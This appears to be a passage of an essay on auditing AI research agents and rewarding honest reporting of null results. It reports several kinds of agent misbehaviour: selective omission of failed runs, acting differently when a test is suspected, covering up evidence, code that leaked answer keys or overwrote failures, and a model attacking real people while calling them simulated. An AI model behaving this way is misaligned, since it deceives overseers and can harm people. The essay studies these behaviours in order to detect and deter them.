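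Bot Mutiny also reports that METR attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI. METR called this a guess and said other factors had probably contributed to the faster progress in late 2025.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could argue that progress jumped once, with the release of Mythos, but did not otherwise speed up. The scores of unreleased models make that explanation much harder to defend. An outsider without those scores could therefore have analysed the public record correctly and still reached the wrong conclusion.

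METR also compared a public report with its private version, much as an auditor compares an agent's paper with its logs. Anthropic's public report in August said that AI had sped up its research significantly, though "not yet by a factor of 2." According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely to be too high than too low, but the company also considered an overall speed-up above 2 plausible. From figures in the private report, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97.

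The public statement was literally true of that indicator, since 1.97 is less than 2. But most readers would take "not yet by a factor of 2" to mean well below 2, and METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. Only someone with the private figures could have noticed the problem. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

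Anthropic's redactions limited what readers could check. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, and a table in its report lists the important evidence it could and could not discuss. According to Mowshowitz, the material Anthropic removed included the analysis of bottlenecks that might slow further acceleration, so readers learn that METR saw no clear bottleneck but not what it examined. Publishing the missing evidence might not settle the matter, since METR writes that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

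Outsiders could still conclude that progress had probably accelerated, though by an uncertain amount. They also knew that METR, which had wide access, found the private evidence consistent with this, but they could not check whether METR had interpreted that evidence correctly.

METR's record gives some reason to trust it. METR (2025) found that the redactions in an earlier Anthropic report, on the risk of sabotage by its models, were justified on balance. But in May, METR (2026) publicly criticised Anthropic's February risk report for not adequately supporting its conclusion. One weakness was a staff survey with too few respondents and poorly framed questions. METR did not soften this criticism, as an organisation that depends on a company's permission might have been expected to.

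The arrangement still depends on the developer's permission, and a developer with something serious to hide could refuse or limit access. Mowshowitz therefore supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic. A subpoena would not depend on the company's goodwill, though legislators would still need experts to interpret what they received.

### Auditors that miss the same things

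No human team could read the logs of thousands of runs, so agents will do much of the auditing. An auditor built on the same model as the research agent, or trained on similar text, may accept the same faulty argument. Two auditors that each miss 20% of hidden results will together miss only 4% if their errors are independent, but still 20% if they miss the same results.

Repeating an audit with one model can't reveal a blind spot that every run shares. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues had two language models judge the same submissions, each model gave the same answer on at least 93% of items when it repeated an audit, but the two agreed on only 81% of integrity items. An operator who ran either model four times would see consistent verdicts and could easily mistake them for correct ones.

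Using a different company's model as the auditor may help, but an independent auditor can still miss most problems if it is weak. Alfaqeeh and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Song in which a second model found errors that a reviewer using the same model as the agent missed, but the reviewer's ability mattered as much as its independence. Combining different kinds of checks should help more. A well-written explanation doesn't affect a program that compares numbers with files, and a person who understands the experiment may notice that the experiment's comparison was unfair from the start.

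Operators can measure what their auditors miss by planting known errors in some reports, as Luo and colleagues did. The planted errors should include cases where the agent's log is incomplete, or the test will overstate how well the audit works. The errors should also come from a source other than the auditing model, which is unlikely to invent errors it can't recognise.

### Agents that suspect a test

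Tests of an agent's honesty can mislead if the agent behaves better when it thinks it is being tested. It might report every failed run in a test it recognises but leave some out in ordinary work. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation that examines models before release, warns in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that no developer can yet guarantee an agent's good behaviour, which makes it more important to track what agents do in use.

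*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the technical report behind AISI's warning, concludes that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening, some faster than AISI expected. Monitors often read a model's written reasoning as well as its actions, so an audit that depends on finding an admission in that reasoning may become less useful with newer models.

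An incident at AISI in July 2026 shows how such reasoning can mislead. During a cybersecurity test, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people outside the test by tampering with software they might use. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation in simulations. The model frequently reasoned that its targets were simulated and gave invalid justifications. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The investigators found similar results in models from other companies.

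They recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as a simulation. The same rule would suit research agents. If an agent drops failed runs and notes that the task is probably a test, the auditor should still count the omission, because the agent might also mistake real work for a test.

Auditing finished work avoids some of this difficulty. An operator can let agents complete their ordinary tasks and then choose at random which reports to inspect. Nothing in a task shows whether its report will be audited, so an agent can't limit its honesty to the audited reports. If it suspects that every task is a test, it may report more fully throughout, which is what the operator wants. Staged tests are still necessary before a model's release, when there is no ordinary work to audit, and for situations too dangerous to allow in practice.

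Even random audits fail if the agent can alter the records first. In October 2026 METR warned that AI systems were beginning to cover up evidence of misbehaviour, and argued that developers should protect the tools for observing these systems as they would critical security systems. For a research agent, that means keeping the log, the list of runs and the choice of reports to audit where the agent has no permission to change them.

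## Rewarding agents for reporting in full

Audits make hiding a result riskier, but an agent or its owner may still gain by hiding it. Changing the reward can remove the gain, for example by giving a null result as much credit as a positive one. This could prevent omissions that no auditor would detect, and would save some of the cost of auditing. But rewarding openness requires measuring it, and people and agents may find an easier way to score well than being open.

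### Badges for open data

The best-studied reward for openness among scientists is a badge, a small symbol at the top of a paper. In January 2014, *Psychological Science* began awarding one to authors who put all their shareable data in an open archive. *Badges to Acknowledge Open Practices* (Kidwell, Lazarević and colleagues, 2016) compared 838 of the journal's articles with 1,640 from four psychology journals that offered no badges. The share of *Psychological Science* articles reporting open data rose from 2.5% before the badges to an average of 22.8% afterwards, reaching 39.4% in the first half of 2015. In the other journals, it fell from 3.3% to 2.1%.

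Authors can claim their data are open without providing them, so Kidwell and colleagues also looked for the data on the websites and archives named in the articles.

| Articles that named a website or archive | Number | Data were there | Data seemed complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four journals without badges | 37 | 41% | 16% |
| *Psychological Science* before badges | 10 | 90% | 20% |
| *Psychological Science* after 2013, no badge earned | 18 | 78% | 39% |
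| *Psychological Science* after 2013, badge earned | 46 | 100% | 83% |

Editors awarded the badge only after authors had shown that they met the criteria, so the scheme combined a reward with some checking. The figures can't separate the effects of these two parts, or the effect of badges from that of other changes at the journal. Rowhani-Farid and Barnett (2018), in *Badges for sharing data and code at Biostatistics*, cite Hilda Bastian's criticism that the journal had introduced four other measures in 2014. In their own study of a statistics journal, badges were associated with a rise of only 7.6% in data sharing and had no apparent effect on code sharing.

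*Did awarding badges increase data sharing in BMJ Open?* (Rowhani-Farid, Aldcroft and Barnett, 2020) reports a randomised trial that avoids this problem. The trial randomly divided 160 papers under review at the medical journal into two groups. All the authors received an email about data sharing, but only one group's email offered a badge. Of the papers that remained in the analysis, two of the 57 in the badge group had publicly shared data, as did two of the 54 in the other group.

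So few authors shared data that the trial could not precisely estimate the effect of offering a badge. The odds ratio was 0.9, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.1 to 9.0. If 3.7% of authors share without a badge, as in the control group, an odds ratio of 9 would mean that about 26% share when offered one. The result is therefore hard to reconcile with an increase to 39%, but an increase to 23%, the average at *Psychological Science*, is still possible. Rowhani-Farid and colleagues suggest that patient confidentiality makes medical data harder to share, and that a single email may be a weaker signal than a journal-wide campaign.

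Even a deserved badge certifies only that the data are available. *Incentivising research data sharing* describes an attempt to reproduce the numbers in 25 articles with badges. The researchers succeeded for nine articles without the authors' help and for six more with it. The main obstacle was unclear reporting of the analysis. *Novelty, Consistency, Transparency* repeats a related criticism, that badges can become a goal in themselves.

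This problem would be worse with agents. An agent has no use for a badge, but a developer could give it a bonus in training for depositing data. Depositing files takes an agent much less time than it takes a scientist, so nearly every report would soon earn the bonus, including those with useless files. The bonus would have to depend on something harder to fake, such as whether another program can regenerate the reported numbers from the deposited files.

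### A society of 936 agents

*A Society of AI Scientists* (Ahmad, Schmidgall and colleagues, 2026) describes a twelve-week experiment in which 936 agents gave null results the same credit as positive ones. alphaXiv, which runs a platform for discussing scientific papers, led the experiment. The agents, run by 35 laboratories, shared a preprint server and wrote 936 studies. Each study came with code, raw data and a record linking every number to the result behind it, according to *936 סוכני בינה מלאכותית ניהלו קהילה מדעית משלהם במשך שלושה חודשים* (בליזובסקי, 2026). People chose the hardware, budgets and topics and were supposed to leave the coding and writing to the agents.

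*A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) reports that the agents were fairly open about their failures. In the first laboratory, 20 of the 62 agents openly corrected their own claims before publishing. They made 32 corrections in all, often within hours of posting the claim. Once null results earned equal credit, other agents cited them as often as positive ones. Only 22.6% of all the agents' studies reported support for their main hypothesis, compared with 96% of the ordinary psychology papers and 44% of the registered reports that Scheel and colleagues examined.

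Nobody ran a similar society as a control in which only positive results earned credit, so the agents might have reported their failures anyway. About two-thirds of the agents ran on Claude models, whose training may have made them candid, and the agents knew that anyone on the server could run their code. The low success rate could also mean that they chose poor hypotheses. To isolate the effect of credit, an experimenter would have to give some laboratories equal credit for positive and negative results and others credit for positive results only, then compare the agents' papers with a complete register of their runs.

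A report of a null result is also less useful if it misinterprets the result. Of 552 abstracts with null results, 68% treated a non-significant result as proof that there was no effect. It would be the same mistake to conclude from the *BMJ Open* trial that badges do nothing, because its data fit both a harmful effect and a large benefit. Other agents that trust an abstract that makes this mistake may drop an idea that works.

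If every null result earns as much credit as a positive one, running small, weak experiments could become the easiest way to earn credit. An experiment with a 20% chance of detecting a real effect will return a null result 80% of the time even when the effect exists. A better rule would give credit for a null result only if its confidence interval excludes any effect large enough to matter.

Rewarding agents for reporting failure may also make them try less hard to succeed. Ahmad and colleagues compared 125 of the agents' studies on continual learning (training a model on new tasks without losing old skills) with 166 papers from major conferences. Of the conference papers, 76% had a fix that beat the strongest existing method, compared with 11% of the agents' studies. But conferences prefer papers with successful methods, so the 76% leaves out many human failures, which may explain some of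 the gap. The agents' limited ability may also explain some of it.

Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work* (2026) reported that the agents' research was more rigorous than humans' research. That advantage came entirely from the first laboratory, which had a structured process for replicating results. Papers from the other 34 laboratories did not differ significantly from human preprints. If the advantage is real, the replication process is a more likely cause than any reward the laboratories had in common.

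### Referees that object to candour

In the final week, one laboratory founded a journal with agents as editor and referees. It handled 1,408 reviews for $52.65, or less than four cents each. Most of the reviews were based only on the text of the papers, and according to the agent editor, referees working this way "cannot tell a disclosed weakness from a hidden one". In an experiment with 16 flawed drafts, the referees caught the flaw in 11. The agents then corrected the drafts and disclosed the remaining limitation, but the referees raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 new versions.

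An author who disclosed a weakness therefore gained almost nothing. The chance of avoiding the objection rose from 31% to 38%, a difference of one draft, which could easily be luck. If referees object to any weakness they can see, the surest way to avoid an objection is to remove every sign of it from the text. Developers who trained agents on such reviews would teach them to conceal weaknesses, even if they told the referees to value honesty.

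Reviewers with access to the code can catch claims it doesn't support. When the referee panel stopped during a credit outage, the editor read the code of three waiting submissions and within 15 minutes found a mismatch between code and claim in each. One program looked up the answer key, another gave the model the functions it was supposed to discover, and a third overwrote failed attempts with the correct answer. About 100 seconds after the editor's warning, a different agent checked its own submission, found leaked answers and withdrew it. Without the leak, its accuracy fell from 91.7% to 64.6%, which was no longer statistically significant. It's unclear from this episode whether the agent acted out of honesty or because it now expected the editor to look.

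Referees could treat disclosure fairly by judging separately whether a weakness affects the conclusion and whether the paper admits it. In the same journal, a guest editor turned 276 criticisms into programs and ran them on the deposited data. Of the 156 criticisms referees had called major, 77 overturned the paper's main conclusion, as did 24 of the 120 minor ones. A score based on the number of major objections would have penalized authors about as often for a harmless weakness as for one that overturned the conclusion.

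The comparison with human preprints also used text-only judges. Two Gemini models read 202 agent papers and 202 human papers, and rated the agents' papers about two points higher out of ten for both rigour and how well their claims matched the evidence. But all 21 text-only judging setups that Maier mentions failed a simple check with scrambled words, so the high marks are weak evidence that the agents reported their work more accurately than people do.

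Another option is to reward referees. *No. 036* (Torres, 2026) describes MoltJournal, a preprint server where agents earn the right to publish by writing reviews that an editor judges adequate. The server draws reviewers from different model families where possible and publishes every review and decision. This gives agents a reason to check one another's work, but they could also earn the right to publish by repeating weaknesses the author has already admitted. Rewarding objections that hold up when someone runs the code would make that harder.

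### Funding proposals before the results exist

A funder can avoid judging results at all by paying for the plan. Asaria, Gandhi and Salomone (2026), in *A Society of Researchers*, built a system called Research City on this principle, which resembles that of a registered report. Its laboratories of agents compete for computing time as follows:

1. A human "mayor" announces a topic, a budget and a time limit, and invites some of the laboratories to apply.
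2. Each lead agent writes a proposal or declines with an argument against doing the work. The system records both.
3. Three judges, each a language model with a single question, score the method, the value and the boldness of every proposal.
4. The highest-ranked proposals receive computing time, and any that they don't use returns to the common pool.

A laboratory receives its funding before anyone knows the result, so it loses no credit for a null result. A proposal to test another laboratory's claim can win funding whether or not the test confirms the claim. The system's papers include a numerical prediction that failed, two remedies for demographic bias that did not work and an unresolved disagreement about a training method. One laboratory reported that the method reached the same quality with about 30% less computing, but not all the other laboratories that tested it agreed.

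These examples are promising, but they come from a few rounds of funding, and Asaria and colleagues have not yet compared the system with a differently organised group of agents given the same resources. The models or their instructions could again explain why the agents reported failures. The designers told the agents to advance their field and counted a negative result as a valid outcome, which alone might have made them more candid.

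Reputation can also bring back the old motive. In Research City, an agent's reputation depends on the success of its projects, and the designers can choose whether the judges see it. Suppose the judges fund 40% of proposals from laboratories whose last project succeeded and 25% from the others, and that a grant is worth $1,000. Making a failure look like a success then adds $150 to the expected value of each later proposal. After seven proposals, the total gain exceeds the original grant. Asaria and colleagues propose a lottery among proposals near the funding line, which would narrow the gap in funding rates. Counting a well-executed negative result as a success would remove the motive more directly, but they leave open whether to do so.

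Agents can try to influence the judging as well. One small call drew nearly a hundred proposals, because an agent can write one with so little effort. Language models judge the proposals, and their ratings may be a poor guide to quality. Bao and colleagues collected 25,139 sets of ratings of research ideas from 6,749 scientists and found that automated evaluators agreed only weakly with the scientists. An agent could learn to write what the judges like and then do careless work, since payment doesn't depend on the result. To address this, Research City uses "skeptic" agents, which propose replications and never exchange messages with the agents whose work they check. If skeptics earned more for refuting a claim than for confirming it, they would have a reason not to report successful replications.

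In one funded project, an agent listed the jobs running on the shared computers, mistook another laboratory's experiment for its own earlier work and cited its results. Advance funding did not prevent this misattribution. Asaria and colleagues also cite an experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues on price-fixing in simulated markets. Enforced rules cut severe collusion among agents from 50% of runs to 5.6%, while a written prohibition in the prompt did not reliably reduce it. Although the experiment concerned pricing rather than research reports, it is evidence against relying on instructions alone.

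### A market for null results

Research City's rewards apply only within one organisation. A company with a null result gains nothing from telling outsiders, so Tomašev and colleagues propose letting it sell the result through their shared registry of experiments. They point out that agents reasoning only from public data may propose experiments that private laboratories have already rejected.

In 1962, the economist Kenneth Arrow pointed out that buyers can't tell what information is worth until they have seen it, and then they no longer need to pay for it. A null result is even harder to sell, because offering it for sale reveals much of it. A company would probably have published, patented or used a successful result, so a buyer can guess that the experiment failed. The company can then sell only the evidence that the failure was genuine.

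Tomašev and colleagues would ideally price data by how much they reduce the buyer's uncertainty, which they call notoriously hard to evaluate beforehand. Uncertainty about a yes-or-no question with probability p can be measured in bits:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p).

Suppose a buyer thinks a method has a 50% chance of working, which is 1 bit of uncertainty. A large, careful experiment with a null result might lower the chance to 10%, leaving 0.47 bits, so the record is worth 0.53 bits. A small, careless experiment with a null result might lower it only to 45%, which removes less than 0.01 bits. Both results would be recorded as "no effect", and the buyer can't tell which one is for sale without examining the details.

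Pricing null results by the buyer's uncertainty would discourage some worthless experiments. With a fixed fee for each null result, an agent could test thousands of hopeless ideas and sell the failures. With uncertainty pricing, a buyer who already gives an idea a 1% chance would pay for at most 0.08 bits. But a seller could still invent a failure for a plausible idea, and a buyer who believed it would never run the experiment that could expose the fraud. A market would therefore need deposited logs, occasional replications, and refunds for records that proved false.

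Some technical proposals could make it easier for buyers to inspect data before paying for it. An owner could keep the data in a protected computing environment, where the buyer's agent runs a program and takes away only a summary. The agent could check the sample size and the code before its operator decided whether to buy the full record. Tomašev and colleagues also suggest royalties, paid automatically if someone's data later contribute to a profitable discovery. Royalties suit null results poorly, because a null result is valuable mostly for the experiments it saves others from running, and those produce no revenue to share.

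Charging for a result also limits who learns it. Some companies might sell failures they would never have disclosed, but others might start charging for results they would have posted for free. Celera's licences reduced later research on its genes, and academic groups might similarly be unable to afford the most useful null results. A public fund could avoid this by buying records and releasing them, as Williams suggested for Celera's genes.

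### Confessions that carry no penalty

The schemes so far change what researchers and companies earn, while confession training changes what the model learns. If a grader sees only the final report and gives low marks for admitted failures, training can teach a model to leave them out. In *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (2025), OpenAI's researchers tried to separate the reward for honesty from the reward for the task. After GPT-5 Thinking had answered a request, they asked it for a confession, a second report on whether it had followed its instructions and where it had fallen short. Another model graded the confession only for honesty, and the confession could not affect the score for the original answer.

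A small calculation shows why the separation matters. Let q be the chance that the grader catches a false denial, and e the chance that it wrongly rejects a true admission. If the grader gives 1 for a confession it accepts and 0 for one it rejects, admitting a fault earns 1 − e on average and denying it earns 1 − q. Honesty therefore pays whenever

q > e.

In the earlier example, where an admitted failure scored 0.3 on the task, the grader had to catch more than 70% of omissions for honesty to score higher on average. With a separate confession, a grader that catches 20% of false denials is enough if it rejects fewer than 20% of true admissions. The grader must also penalise invented faults, or the model could get full marks by confessing to everything.

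In one test, the model had to write code that ran impossibly fast. It set the timer to zero, then admitted this in its confession. Across OpenAI's tests, which aimed to provoke bad behaviour, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases on average. That average includes cases where the model did nothing wrong, so the share of misbehaviour it hid is higher. If it had misbehaved in a fifth of cases, for example, it would have hidden 22% of its misbehaviour. Training improved the honesty of confessions only modestly, since the model often confessed without it.

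Most of the missing confessions seem to have occurred because the model did not realise it had done anything wrong. The same limit would apply to many research reports. For example, Claude Fable 5 could not have confessed that four experiments were missing, because its own faulty check had misled it into thinking they were there. Asking for confessions is better suited to cases like InnovationEval, where the agents knew that their reruns would inflate the scores. A request for a confession might have alerted the operator to the inflated scores, though OpenAI's tests on a model it has since replaced are only indirect evidence of this.

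Confession training also doesn't remove the incentive to hide failures in the report itself, because the task grader still gives a higher score to a report that hides them. The report may therefore still mislead anyone who doesn't read the confession. Before passing the report on, an operator would have to attach the confession or have the agent correct the report.

How well the grader catches false denials depends on what it can see. If the agent learns that the grader never checks the number of runs, it can confess to minor faults and stay silent about the extra runs. A register of runs kept by the computing platform would let the grader check. The developer could ask the agent how many runs it made, how it chose the one it reported and what the others showed, then grade the answers against the register. Training on thousands of such cases might produce agents that also report their runs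 accurately where no register exists. An experimenter could test this by hiding the register from the grader in some tasks and keeping a copy to check the agent's answers.

People could undo the separation without changing the training scores. If operators reject every report that comes with a confession, or a developer releases whichever version of a model confesses least, they again penalize models for admitting faults. Developers would then tend to select both models that misbehave less and models that merely confess less, and could not tell which were which from the confessions alone. A developer can avoid this by comparing models on independent records of what they did, and using confessions only to find and correct faults in individual reports.
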